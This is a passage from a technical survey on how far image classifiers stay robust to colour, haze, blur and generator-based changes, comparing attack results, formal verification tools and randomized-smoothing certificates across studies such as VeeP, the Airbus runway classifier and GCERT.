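The table applies each change to an orange pixel with red, green and blue values of (0.9, 0.5, 0.1).

| Change | New value of v | Setting | New pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | v + b | b = 0.2 | (1, 0.7, 0.3) |
| Contrast | c · v | c = 1.5 | (1, 0.75, 0.15) |
| Gamma | v^γ | γ = 2 | (0.81, 0.25, 0.01) |
| Saturation | l + (v − l) · s′/s | s = 0.8, s′ = 0.4 | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) |
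| Hue | same lightness and saturation, new angle | 120° | (0.1, 0.9, 0.5) |
| Channel removal | 0 in one channel | blue | (0.9, 0.5, 0) |

Clipping affects the first two rows. The contrast formula gives 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 for red, which clipping reduces to 1. Dividing by 1.5 afterwards gives 0.67, not the original 0.9. Gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the mid-tones, keeps every value between 0 and 1, so it needs no clipping.

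The saturation and hue rows use the HSL system (hue, saturation, lightness). Lightness l is halfway between the largest and smallest of the three values, here 0.5. Saturation is (max − min)/(1 − |2l − 1|), here 0.8. A saturation of 0 makes the pixel grey. Hue is an angle on the colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. When red is the largest value and blue the smallest, the angle is 60° × (green − blue)/(max − min), so this pixel's hue is 30°.

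A hue shift keeps a pixel's largest and smallest channel values but can change which channels hold them. Within each 60° sector of the hue wheel, one channel stays at the maximum, another stays at the minimum, and the third varies linearly between them.

### When colour carries the label

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, treat every hue as harmless because people tend to name objects by their shape. This is reasonable for lorries and ships but not for every task. De and Pedersen, in *Impact of Colour on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, note that a program that detects plant diseases must respond to slight differences in colour, whereas one that processes faces should not. They also cite earlier work in which recognising deer, foxes and landscapes depended heavily on colour. A tester therefore needs to set the permitted hue range for each task, and perhaps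 for each class.

### Tests on recoloured photographs

Hosseini and Poovendran attacked VGG16, a standard network that classified 93.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For each picture, they tried up to 1,000 random combinations of a hue shift and a saturation shift, stopping at the first error. The hue shift could take any value from the first try, while the limit on the saturation shift grew with each try. The attack reduced accuracy to 5.7%.

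A single random hue shift fooled the network on just over 14% of pictures. Its average accuracy across all hues was therefore roughly 80% to 86%, depending on whether the 14% includes pictures it had already misclassified before the shift. Training on randomly recoloured pictures raised accuracy under the attack to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on unchanged pictures by almost four percentage points.

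A large hue shift can change the pattern of light and dark as well as the colours, because some hues look brighter than others. Turning the orange pixel by 240° gives the violet (0.5, 0.1, 0.9), and with the usual weights for converting colour to grey, its grey value falls from 0.57 to 0.31. The largest of the pixel's three values stays the same. Hosseini and Poovendran kept this value constant for every pixel and regarded this as preserving the brightness and the structure of the object. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge attacked images, includes their attack in its experiments and screens out colour-blind participants.

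In 2021, De and Pedersen tested fixed colour changes on 49,101 ImageNet photographs. The table shows accuracy for three of the networks they tested. EfficientNet-B0 and B7 are the smallest and largest of one series, and this version of B7 was also trained on extra unlabelled pictures.

| Change | ResNet | EfficientNet-B0 | EfficientNet-B7, extra pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 76.8% | 86.8% |
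| Only 64 colours | 76.5% | 74.2% | 85.0% |
| Greyscale | 67.4% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Every hue set to red | 67.6% | 66.5% | 82.3% |
| No blue | 67.0% | 68.7% | 83.9% |
| No red | 60.6% | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| No green | 48.6% | 51.1% | 79.1% |
| Only blue | 18.6% | 18.0% | 63.2% |

The ResNet lost 11 points when the pictures were grey and 60 when only the blue channel remained. Missing colour information alone can't explain the second loss, since grey pictures lack it too. De and Pedersen found that networks classified many of the blue pictures as underwater subjects, such as jellyfish, or as night scenes. When every hue became red, the wrong answers were often pomegranates, red wine and meat markets. The networks were therefore using the overall tint to help identify the subject.

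De and Pedersen conclude that larger models are more robust. Most of their comparisons support this, but among the models trained without extra pictures, B5 classified 54.8% of blue-only photographs correctly and the larger B6 only 36.6%. The study tests each change at only one setting, so it doesn't show how accuracy varies with the strength of the change.

Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, laid 27 uniform colours over 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a transparency of 0.4. If this means the overlay had a weight of 0.4, the new image is 0.6x + 0.4c, where c is the overlay colour. Every overlay then lowers the contrast by the same factor and adds a constant to each channel. Black, grey and white overlays, which add the same constant to all three channels, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points from a clean accuracy of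 85.8%. Coloured overlays, which change the channels unequally, lowered it by 10 to 37 points, with magenta the worst.

The best network also depended on the colour. Hu and Shi judge ResNet the most robust design, but under the magenta overlay GoogLeNet scored 67.3% and ResNet-50 only 49.3%. Their accuracies on unaltered images are suspiciously high. VGG-19 scored 82.5%, compared with 72.4% in De and Pedersen's study. Some of the photographs may have come from the networks' training data, which would make the absolute scores too high.

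These networks date from 2012 to 2021, and their scores are a poor guide to current models. In the 2026 tests by Saxena and colleagues, even heavy darkening did little harm on average, but the tests used a single fixed setting and did not search for the most harmful colour change.

### Why colour is often easier to certify than noise

A proof for an ℓ∞ ball covers the brightness shifts inside it, but it must also cover perturbations that can change the score far more. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 weights, half of them +1 and half −1. In a ball of radius 0.1, an adversary can raise every value with a positive weight by 0.1 and lower the others by 0.1, which changes the score by 0.1 × 3,072, or about 307. A brightness shift of 0.1 adds 153.6 through the positive weights and subtracts the same amount through the negative ones, so the score stays the same.

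When pixel values are whole numbers, a computer can sometimes check every case, as with the 511 brightness shifts in VeriVis. Contrast has more settings, but their number doesn't depend on the size of the picture, because all pixels with the same value change in the same way. As the contrast factor c varies, the rounded value of c · v for an original level v changes only when c · v crosses the midpoint between two levels. There are 255 non-zero levels with at most 255 crossings each, so changing the contrast of any photograph produces at most 65,026 different images. At 1,000 images per second, checking them all takes just over a minute.

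Varying brightness and contrast together raises the maximum number of images to about two billion per photograph, which would take 25 days to check, so a verifier or random sampling is needed.

### Adding colour layers to the network

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents Semantify-NN, a tool that, like Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method, adds the colour change as extra layers in front of the classifier. It handles brightness and contrast much as their method does, but also covers saturation, lightness and hue.

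Hue looks harder because its formula has different cases for different parts of the wheel. But for a fixed pixel, each channel is a chain of straight lines in the hue angle, and a sum of ReLUs can reproduce such a chain exactly. With the angle h measured in units of 60°, so that it runs from 0 to 6, the red channel follows

1 − ReLU(h − 1) + ReLU(h − 2) + ReLU(h − 4) − ReLU(h − 5).

This expression equals 1 up to h = 1, falls to 0 at h = 2, stays there until h = 4 and rises back to 1 at h = 5. The red value is the expression times the pixel's (max − min), plus the minimum. For the orange pixel after a shift of 120°, h is 2.5, so the expression is 0 and red is the minimum, 0.1.

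The corners still make verification difficult because each pixel starts at its own hue and so reaches its corners at different shifts. A 32×32 image can have up to 6,144 corners over a full turn of hue, and the straight lines that bound each ReLU become loose over a wide range of shifts. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore divide the range into parts and verify each one separately.

The table gives their average results for hue, converted to degrees. The last column gives the smallest shift that a grid search found to change the prediction.

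| Network | Equal range for every pixel | Separate range for each pixel | Colour layers | Colour layers, divided range | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.2° | 1.7° | 21° | 58° | 87° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.4° | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 0.9° | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |

The first two columns of results use ordinary pixel boxes, which are especially loose for hue changes. If the orange pixel's hue can shift by up to 60° either way, its green value alone can range from 0.1 to 0.9.

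For the last two networks, the largest shifts proven safe are close to the smallest shifts at which an attack succeeded. The gap was similarly small for saturation and lightness. However, Mohapatra and colleagues tested each of 200 images against only one randomly chosen target class, so the shifts that are safe against all classes may be smaller. The networks were also small, and those for CIFAR-10 classified only 60% to 70% of unaltered images correctly.

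### VeeP: choosing how to divide the range

Dividing the range takes a lot of computation when the parts are badly chosen. Branch-and-bound spends much of its time on parts too wide to prove. Uniform splitting uses equal parts, which must be narrow enough for the hardest stretch, so they are needlessly narrow elsewhere.

VeeP, from Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, uses its recent attempts to predict the best width for the next part of the range. It estimates how the lower bound on the margin falls as the part widens, and how much of the range the verifier can prove per minute. This speed is approximately αδe^(−βδ), where δ is the part's width and VeeP fits α and β to earlier attempts. The verifier proves little per run when parts are very narrow, but its running time grows exponentially with width. The speed is greatest at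 δ = 1/β, and VeeP uses that width unless it expects the margin bound to reach zero at a smaller one. After a failure, it tries a narrower part. If even a width of 0.00001 fails, it assumes that the classifier isn't robust there and reports the range proved so far.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen gave each method 90 minutes for most pictures. For each picture, they used a grid search to find the smallest colour change that causes an error, then measured how much of the range up to that change each method could prove safe. On average, VeeP verified 96% of this range within 29 minutes, compared with 73% within 58 minutes for the existing methods.

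| Network and change | Distance to the error | VeeP | Branch-and-bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet, brightness | 0.42 | 100%, 8 min | 100%, 32 min | 89%, 61 min |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet, hue | 202° | 99%, 28 min | 62%, 59 min | 77%, 49 min |
| ImageNet, small AlexNet, brightness | 0.22 | 95%, 69 min | 59%, 88 min | 59%, 83 min |
| ImageNet, small AlexNet, saturation | 0.39 | 97%, 28 min | 79%, 69 min | 71%, 75 min |
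| ImageNet, small AlexNet, hue | 59° | 78%, 41 min | 25%, 67 min | 37%, 68 min |

Hue on ImageNet was VeeP's weakest result. The average of 96% therefore hides a large difference between colour changes, even on the same network.

The ranges also run in only one direction from the original, so a certificate for brightening a picture by up to 0.22 does not cover darkening it, which needs a separate proof. Even so, these are deterministic proofs for 224×224 photographs and sizeable ranges, which would not be feasible if every pixel could vary independently by the same amount. The ranges measure how far the proof extends for each picture, so they are not certified accuracies, which count the pictures proved at a fixed magnitude.

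### Voting over random brightness and contrast

Randomized smoothing can avoid dividing the range by taking a vote over randomly recoloured copies of the picture. Successive brightness shifts add up, as whole-pixel shifts of position do, so the smoothing proof applies to them directly. If the random shifts have a standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, brightness changes smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) cannot change the result. With σ = 0.3, a 91% share certifies a shift of 0.4 in either direction. On a 224×224 colour photograph, that shift has an ℓ2 length of 155, while certificates based on pixel noise have radii of about 1.

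Li and colleagues write a combined change as e^k(x + b), which shifts the brightness by b and then multiplies the contrast by e^k. Applying a second change with parameters k₂ and b₂ gives

e^(k₂)(e^(k₁)(x + b₁) + b₂) = e^(k₁+k₂)(x + b₁ + e^(−k₁)b₂).

Applying a random brightness and contrast change after the adversary's gives another change of the same kind, but the adversary's contrast factor rescales the random brightness shift. For example, raising the contrast by 20% reduces the effective spread of the random brightness shifts by a sixth. The proof has to account for this before comparing the votes with and without the adversary's change.

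Let σ be the standard deviation of the random values of k, and τ that of the random brightness shifts. Li and colleagues first calculate a reduced vote share p̃ that allows for the new spread. If the rival class can have at most the remaining 1 − p̃, the result is safe when

√((k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)τ))²) < Φ⁻¹(p̃).

Suppose σ and τ are both 0.3, the winning class has 99% of the votes, and the adversary raises the contrast by 20%. The reduced share is then 98.8%, and the certificate also covers a brightness shift of up to 0.54.

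The next table gives Li and colleagues' results for 500 pictures from each data set. They trained the networks used in the vote on randomly changed pictures, so the advantage of these networks over the undefended ones comes partly from training.

| Data and range | Undefended, under attack | Smoothed, under attack | Smoothed, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 42.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% |
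| CIFAR-10, brightness and contrast ±40% | 9.6% | 85.8% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 18.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet, brightness and contrast ±40% | 0.0% | 68.4% | 61.4% |

For brightness changes alone, certified accuracy is almost as high as accuracy under attack, so a better proof could raise it only slightly. On ImageNet, the certified accuracy of 70.0% is also close to the undefended network's 74.4% accuracy on clean images. The same method reached a certified accuracy of only 30.4% for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

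### Gamma and General Lipschitz

Applying two gamma corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, since (v^γ₁)^γ₂ = v^(γ₁γ₂), so the logarithms of the exponents add, like brightness shifts. If ln γ has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the winning class has 99% of the votes, the certificate covers exponents from 0.50 to 2.01. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) found that drawing γ from a Rayleigh distribution, which is lopsided and has only positive values, gave better certificates for some ranges.

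Deriving a separate formula for every colour change and combination is laborious. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a numerical procedure for changes that compose in this way. It calculates how fast the winning class could lose votes as the colour parameters move away from zero. To find the worst case, it draws many random changes and ranks them by how quickly each becomes more likely as the parameters move. The worst possible classifier makes its errors on the changes at the top of this list. Adding up the losses along the path to the adversary's setting shows whether the winning share could fall to one half. For brightness alone, this gives the same radius as before, σΦ⁻¹(p).

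In tests on 500 ImageNet photographs, General Lipschitz certified 69% for brightness shifts of up to 0.4 and 62% for brightness and contrast together, compared with 68% and 59% for TSS. Differences this small could be due to chance, and Li and colleagues had reported 70.0% and 61.4% for TSS using many more samples per picture. The gain is clearer for gamma between 1 and 2, where General Lipschitz certified 66%, compared with 54% for Muravev and Petiushko's method. General Lipschitz also certified 62% for gamma and contrast together, for which Korzh and colleagues list no earlier result.

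Certifying brightness and contrast took about 2.7 seconds per photograph on average, after about three minutes of set-up. The procedure estimates its limits from samples and interpolates between them, which adds a numerical error to the usual sampling error of a vote. Korzh and colleagues found that using more samples barely changed the curves, which is reassuring but does not prove that every calculated limit is safe.

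### What clipping and hue do to the proofs

Clipping is a minor problem for a verifier, which can model it exactly, but it breaks the rule smoothing depends on, that two successive shifts equal a single shift by their sum. If an adversary brightens a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3, the image file stores 1. If smoothing then applies a random shift of −0.3, the pixel becomes 0.7, but the proof assumes it returns to 0.9. Li and colleagues' formula has no clipping step, so their certificate strictly covers only changes that keep every value between 0 and 1. This may leave little room for brightening a photograph with bright sky or white walls.

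The amount lost to clipping quickly becomes too large to treat as an additional ℓ2 change. If 1% of the values in a 224×224 photograph each lose 0.1 to clipping, the ℓ2 size of the loss is 3.9. Li and colleagues' certificates for rotation and brightness combined with an additional ℓ2 change allow an ℓ2 change of only 0.05. Rounding to 256 levels causes a similar but smaller mismatch, which Muravev and Petiushko took into account for gamma and contrast.

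Hue changes, by contrast, are harder for verifiers than for smoothing. The corners in the hue formula loosen a verifier's bounds, but they do not affect smoothing, because hue shifts simply add (30° and then 40° is always 70°) and never push a value out of range. If the random shifts are spread evenly over the whole colour wheel, an adversary's shift leaves their distribution unchanged. Apart from rounding, the true vote shares are then the same for every hue shift, so the certificate covers all 360°. This is useful for recognising lorries, but a traffic-light classifier built this way could not use hue to tell red from green.

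## What does a family-by-family evaluation of one classifier show?

Running tests or proofs on one classifier, with the same images for several families of changes, gives a robustness profile, which is the share of images the classifier still labels correctly at each magnitude of each family. The profile shows which families the classifier handles worst. But the shares are easy to misread when the verifier leaves cases undecided or the tester has picked only some of the images.

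### The Airbus runway classifier

While taxiing, pilots have to manage the aircraft and its flight plan while watching for anything in their way. Airbus has used video it recorded on 400 flights to develop classifiers that could help. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) examines an early version, which Airbus does not plan to put in its products. The classifier takes a 32×32-pixel greyscale picture, shrunk from a 224×224 cut-out, and labels it as aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLUs and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%) correctly.

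For these 1,145 pictures, Elboher and colleagues tried to prove that the prediction stays the same under three families of change: noise, brightness and contrast. Noise can change the picture to any point in an ℓ∞ ball around it. Brightness changes shift every pixel by the same amount, up or down. Contrast changes multiply each pixel's difference from the mean value, 0.2585, by a factor c, and the magnitude of the change is the largest allowed distance of c from 1. As in Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method, an extra layer in front of the network produces the brightness and contrast changes. The verifier, Marabou, had up to 22,500 seconds (just over six hours) for each run and 80 hours for each picture.

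| Change | Limit | Proved safe | Refuted | Undecided | Worst-case accuracy on all 1,342 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 48 | 80.0% to 83.5% |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 48 | 71.4% to 75.0% |
| Contrast | 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 82.2% |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 | 62.5% |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 | 18.0% to 18.2% |
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 585 | 17.5% to 61.1% |
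| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 302 | 1.0% to 23.5% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 2 | 1,087 | 56 | 0.1% to 4.3% |

The last column counts the 197 pictures that the classifier misclassified before any change was applied as failures. Its lower figure includes only the pictures proved safe, and its upper figure adds the undecided ones. For noise and brightness, the undecided pictures include 48 that Elboher and colleagues left out of their results because the analysis timed out.

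Their percentages use the remaining 1,097 pictures as the total. The verifier proved 87% of these pictures safe for brightness shifts of up to 0.5, whereas certified accuracy on the full test set is 71%. Both figures are correct, but only the second can be compared with the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 85.3%. Counting only correctly classified pictures always raises the percentage, and raises it more for less accurate classifiers.

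Counting undecided pictures as failures would understate the classifier's robustness. At a noise limit of 0.05, the verifier proved 21% of the 1,097 pictures safe and found counterexamples for 30%. It ran out of time on the other 49%, which may be safe or unsafe. The number of undecided pictures falls as the noise limit rises, because counterexamples become easier to find. The noise profile is therefore least certain at the smallest noise limit, which is also the most relevant one in practice.

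Still, the classifier is weakest against noise. Even if every undecided picture were safe at 0.05, accuracy would be only 61%, below the 71% proved for brightness shifts ten times as large. Some difference is inevitable because a noise ball contains every brightness shift of the same size, but the gap is far wider than that requires.

Elboher and colleagues discuss thermal noise, shot noise and dim light as sources of noise, but their proofs concern the most harmful pattern within the limit, which can do far more damage than random noise of the same size. Ordinary camera noise would therefore not necessarily defeat the classifier. Shrinking the picture by averaging would also cut independent camera noise, here to about a seventh.

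Measured by how far the pixel values move, the classifier is more sensitive to contrast than to brightness. A contrast limit of 0.5 moves a white pixel by at most 0.37 and a pixel of average value not at all, while a brightness limit of 0.5 moves every pixel by up to 0.5. Yet the classifier failed on more than twice as many pictures under contrast. Elboher and colleagues instead conclude that it is about equally robust to both, which they find reassuring because outdoor lighting is hard to predict.

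The brightness proofs also ignore clipping. Darkening an average pixel by 0.5 gives a value of about −0.24, which a camera would record as 0. At large shifts, the proofs therefore do not cover the pictures a camera would produce.

### Why one proof settles many others

Elboher and colleagues checked each picture under every combination of five noise limits (including zero) and six brightness limits, which makes 29 cases besides the unchanged picture. Many of these cases are redundant. A noise limit of 0.1 allows every change that a limit of 0.05 allows, so a proof at 0.1 also covers 0.05, and a counterexample at 0.05 is also a counterexample at 0.1.

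Their algorithm starts at the highest noise limit with no brightness shift. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every larger brightness limit at that noise limit fails too, so the algorithm moves to the next lower noise limit. If the verifier finds a proof, every smaller noise limit at that brightness limit is also safe, so the algorithm moves to the next higher brightness limit. For a picture that fails at noise limits of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, three runs therefore settle 18 of the 29 cases.

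Without timeouts, this takes at most ten runs per picture. A run that times out doesn't settle any other case, so the algorithm then has to search the smaller noise limits separately. It needed 13,231 runs, about 12 per picture, and deduced the other 59% of the results. For contrast changes, which have only one limit to vary, a binary search deduced 62%.

When the algorithm proves a picture safe at one noise limit, it also counts that picture as safe at smaller noise limits. It doesn't do the same for brightness limits, although a proof for a larger limit also covers smaller ones. At a noise limit of 0.2, for example, the published counts show two pictures proved safe for brightness shifts of up to 0.2 but only one for shifts of up to 0.1. Applying each proof to smaller brightness limits as well would settle a few more cases without any new runs.

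### What aviation regulators expect

Elboher and colleagues chose this classifier partly because aircraft makers will have to certify such systems. They report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sees formal verification as a likely way to show that a neural network meets its requirements. EASA also considers current verification methods limited in the network sizes and kinds of property they can handle, and in its AI roadmap it calls for more general guarantees of stability than proofs around single images.

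The runway study has both limits. The verifier timed out on many pictures of only 32×32 pixels, and its proofs apply to the test pictures and the stated changes around them, not to every picture an aircraft might record. Elboher and colleagues name no perturbation families, magnitudes or pass marks that EASA requires, so their account gives no basis for calling a certified accuracy of 71% for brightness a pass or a failure.

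### Choosing changes from the place of use

A developer can also choose which image changes to test based on the conditions in which the classifier will work. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses haze, increased contrast and blur, each with a magnitude ε from 0 to 1. Haze mixes every pixel with a fixed haze colour C, giving x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC, so only the haze colour remains at ε = 1.

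Paterson and colleagues formally verified robustness only to haze, and used testing for contrast and blur. Haze suits a verifier because, for a fixed picture and haze colour, each new pixel is a linear function of ε. Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), is not linear in ε, but substituting c = 1/(1 − ε) turns it into 0.5 + c(x − 0.5), which is linear in c and has the same form as the contrast change in the runway study. A verifier could therefore have handled contrast too, with extra ReLUs for the clipping. Blur is harder because each new pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, and the weights depend on ε through a bell curve.

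Which network is most accurate depends on how strongly the image is changed. Paterson and colleagues trained six networks to recognise seven German speed-limit signs. The two convolutional networks were almost equally accurate on unaltered images, at 98.8% and 98.4%, but the second was more accurate at haze levels above about 0.7. Of the four simpler networks, the one that was most accurate on unaltered images (86.8%) fell behind the others with even a little haze. Another did fairly well with haze but badly with contrast changes. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional networks were 84% to 85% accurate on unaltered images, but once blur exceeded 0.7 they did worse than networks that were about 50% accurate on unaltered images.

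Paterson and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could measure the haze and switch networks accordingly. An engineer would first have to relate ε to something measurable, such as visibility in metres, because they use it only as a stand-in for the haze's density.

The results for separate classes also show how a high score can mislead. Both convolutional networks were almost unaffected by haze on 50 km/h signs because they label a plain haze-coloured picture "50 km/h", even though it contains no sign.

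### An error that the search missed

For the formal checks, Paterson and colleagues used two of the simplest networks for each data set and 30 pictures. They looked for the lowest haze level at which each prediction changes, and compared the verifier's answer with that of an ordinary test. On the traffic signs, the two always agreed. On CIFAR-10, they differed for one picture of a lorry:

| Haze level | 0.05 | 0.072 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.365 |
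|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | lorry | car | car | car | lorry | lorry | bird |

The test reported the first error at 0.365, five times the true level. It used binary search, which halves the range at each step and keeps the half where the prediction seems to change. The search started at 0.5, where the network was evidently wrong. It would next have tried 0.25, where the network was probably right, and then searched only above 0.25.

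Binary search is valid for proofs because a proof at haze level 0.25 covers all levels up to 0.25. A correct prediction at 0.25 covers only that level, so a tester without a verifier should sweep the whole range.

The formal checks also show that an ℓ∞ result cannot replace a haze result. For one traffic sign, both networks failed at an ℓ∞ change of 0.002, but one withstood haze up to 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. For another sign, the network that failed at the smaller ℓ∞ change withstood more haze.

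### Learning a family from examples

Some changes, such as snowfall, have no simple formula. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the formula with a generator, a network trained on pairs of original and altered pictures. From an original picture x and a short list of numbers z, it produces an altered picture

x′ = G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)),

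where μ and σ are networks that set a starting point and a scale for each picture. The magnitude δ limits the length of z. As in the shear benchmark of the 2026 competition, a verifier then treats the generator and the classifier as one network, here with z as its input. The generator ends in smooth S-shaped functions, so Wu and colleagues also developed a way to tighten a verifier's bounds on these functions where a false counterexample shows that they are too loose.

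The next table shows how many of 100 pictures were certified for each change. The pictures are the first 100 that the classifier labelled correctly, and each proof had a time limit of 20 minutes.

| Data and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 |
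| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The number of certified pictures falls most sharply for shear, from 76 to 4 when δ doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers use such results to find the changes a network is especially vulnerable to. The table is a good guide for this, but it doesn't show that the classifier fails on the 96 pictures left uncertified at δ = 0.2, which could be either genuine errors or timeouts.

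The columns are also not comparable between changes, because each generator has its own scale. For example, δ = 0.2 may mean a strong shear but a slight change in brightness. A value of δ = 0 does not necessarily mean no change either, because the generator then produces G(x, μ(x)), which may differ from the original picture.

Training also affects the profile. Wu and colleagues trained the same classifier in four ways and tried to certify the first 500 correctly classified digits under shear. Accuracy under shear in this table is an average over generated pictures.

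| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under shear | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Against worst-case pixel changes | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| With generated pictures | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Invariant risk minimisation, which trains a network to rely on features that remain useful across conditions, gave a much higher certified share than ordinary training at 0.05 and a much lower one at 0.1, so the ranking depends on the magnitude, as it does with haze. Wu and colleagues conclude that this network is significantly less robust at 0.1 than the one trained against worst-case pixel changes, although the two have nearly the same average accuracy under shear. They may be right, but the network may instead be harder to verify, and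 a count of proofs can't distinguish between these explanations. Training on generated pictures has a clearer advantage, since it improves both the average accuracy and the number of proofs.

### What a generator leaves out

A proof of this kind covers only pictures that the generator can produce. Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, under favourable conditions, a generator comes close to almost every real example of the change it has learnt. But the proof does not cover a real foggy picture that is only close to a generated one. Covering it would require a second proof for a small norm ball around each generated picture.

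The opposite mismatch occurs when the generator produces a picture that no longer looks like the original object. A counterexample then reveals a fault in the generator, not the classifier. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend that people inspect both the generated pictures and the counterexamples.

### Moving along one direction in a generator

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, also use generators, which turn points in a space of numbers, called the latent space, into pictures. Their system, GCERT, allows the change in only one direction. Moving a point along one direction should rotate the object, while another direction should enlarge it or open a person's eyes. All pictures from the original up to a chosen amount of change then correspond to a straight line segment in the latent space.

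If the generator and the classifier are built from ReLUs and linear layers, a verifier can follow this segment exactly, piece by piece, as in the earlier brightness example. This took one to four seconds per digit for 100 MNIST digits. Yuan and colleagues report that the largest rotation that left a prediction unchanged averaged 41° for a network without convolutional layers and 72° for the deepest convolutional network. Training the latter on geometrically altered digits raised its average to 90°.

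These angles are exact for the generated pictures, but are only as reliable for real rotations as the generator is. Ordinary latent directions often change several properties at once, so Yuan and colleagues calculate directions that should change only one. They also add a training penalty to make the pictures change gradually. To check the result, they drew a rectangle around the digit and measured the rectangle's angle, size and position at sampled points. All the samples passed the test for gradual change, but the rectangle's angle can be correct even if some pixels don't have the values a true rotation would give them.

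For rotations of up to 30 degrees, the range between a pixel's lowest and highest values averaged 0.075 in GCERT and 0.120 in DeepG. Yuan and colleagues attribute the narrower range to GCERT's greater precision, but it could also mean that GCERT's generator missed some real values. DeepG's limits contain every value that a true rotation can produce, while GCERT's contain only values from generated pictures.

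As well as finding the largest safe change, the method can measure average-case robustness along the line. It computes limits on the share of generated changes for which the network keeps its answer, without sampling individual pictures. In one experiment, a network judged whether two photographs showed the same person. It kept its answer for between 60% and 70% of the generated changes when the generator closed the eyes or added glasses in one photograph, and for at least 97% when the generator turned the face.

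For larger pictures, Yuan and colleagues use an incomplete verifier. On 500 road scenes, they certified that a steering network kept its decision for 96% of scenes in light fog, 75% in medium fog and 62% in heavy fog. They note that the remaining scenes may be false alarms caused by loose bounds. They also say GCERT cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training data, although a developer can add examples and train the generator further. For instance, if the generator was trained only on daytime fog, GCERT cannot certify a network against fog lit by headlamps at night.

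## Does robustness in one family carry over to other families, to combinations and to real images?

A robustness profile covers only the changes that were tested. In use, a classifier also has to handle untested kinds of change, several changes at once, and photographs that differ from its training images in ways no formula describes.

### Transfer between families

In *Beyond Lp Norms* (2021), Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang trained a separate ResNet-50 on ImageNet for each of 24 image changes, then attacked every network with all 24. Their attack tries 50 random settings of a change on each picture and keeps the most harmful one. The table shows the average gain or loss in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, compared with a network trained on unaltered pictures. Where the training and attack groups match, the average excludes the change the network was trained on.

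| Training change from | Geometric attacks | Noise | Blur | Colour | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | +10 | +2 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | +6 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| Blur | −1 | +3 | +8 | −6 | 0 |
| Colour | 0 | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Weather | −2 | +2 | −1 | −3 | +9 |

Training on a change raised accuracy under that same change by 27 to 38 points, depending on the group. Accuracy under other changes in the same group rose by 6 to 20 points, while accuracy under changes in other groups fell by a quarter of a point on average. The 20-point gain for colour is weaker evidence of transfer, because that group contains only two similar changes, one to brightness and one to gamma and contrast. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under changes in other groups instead rose by 2.3 points.

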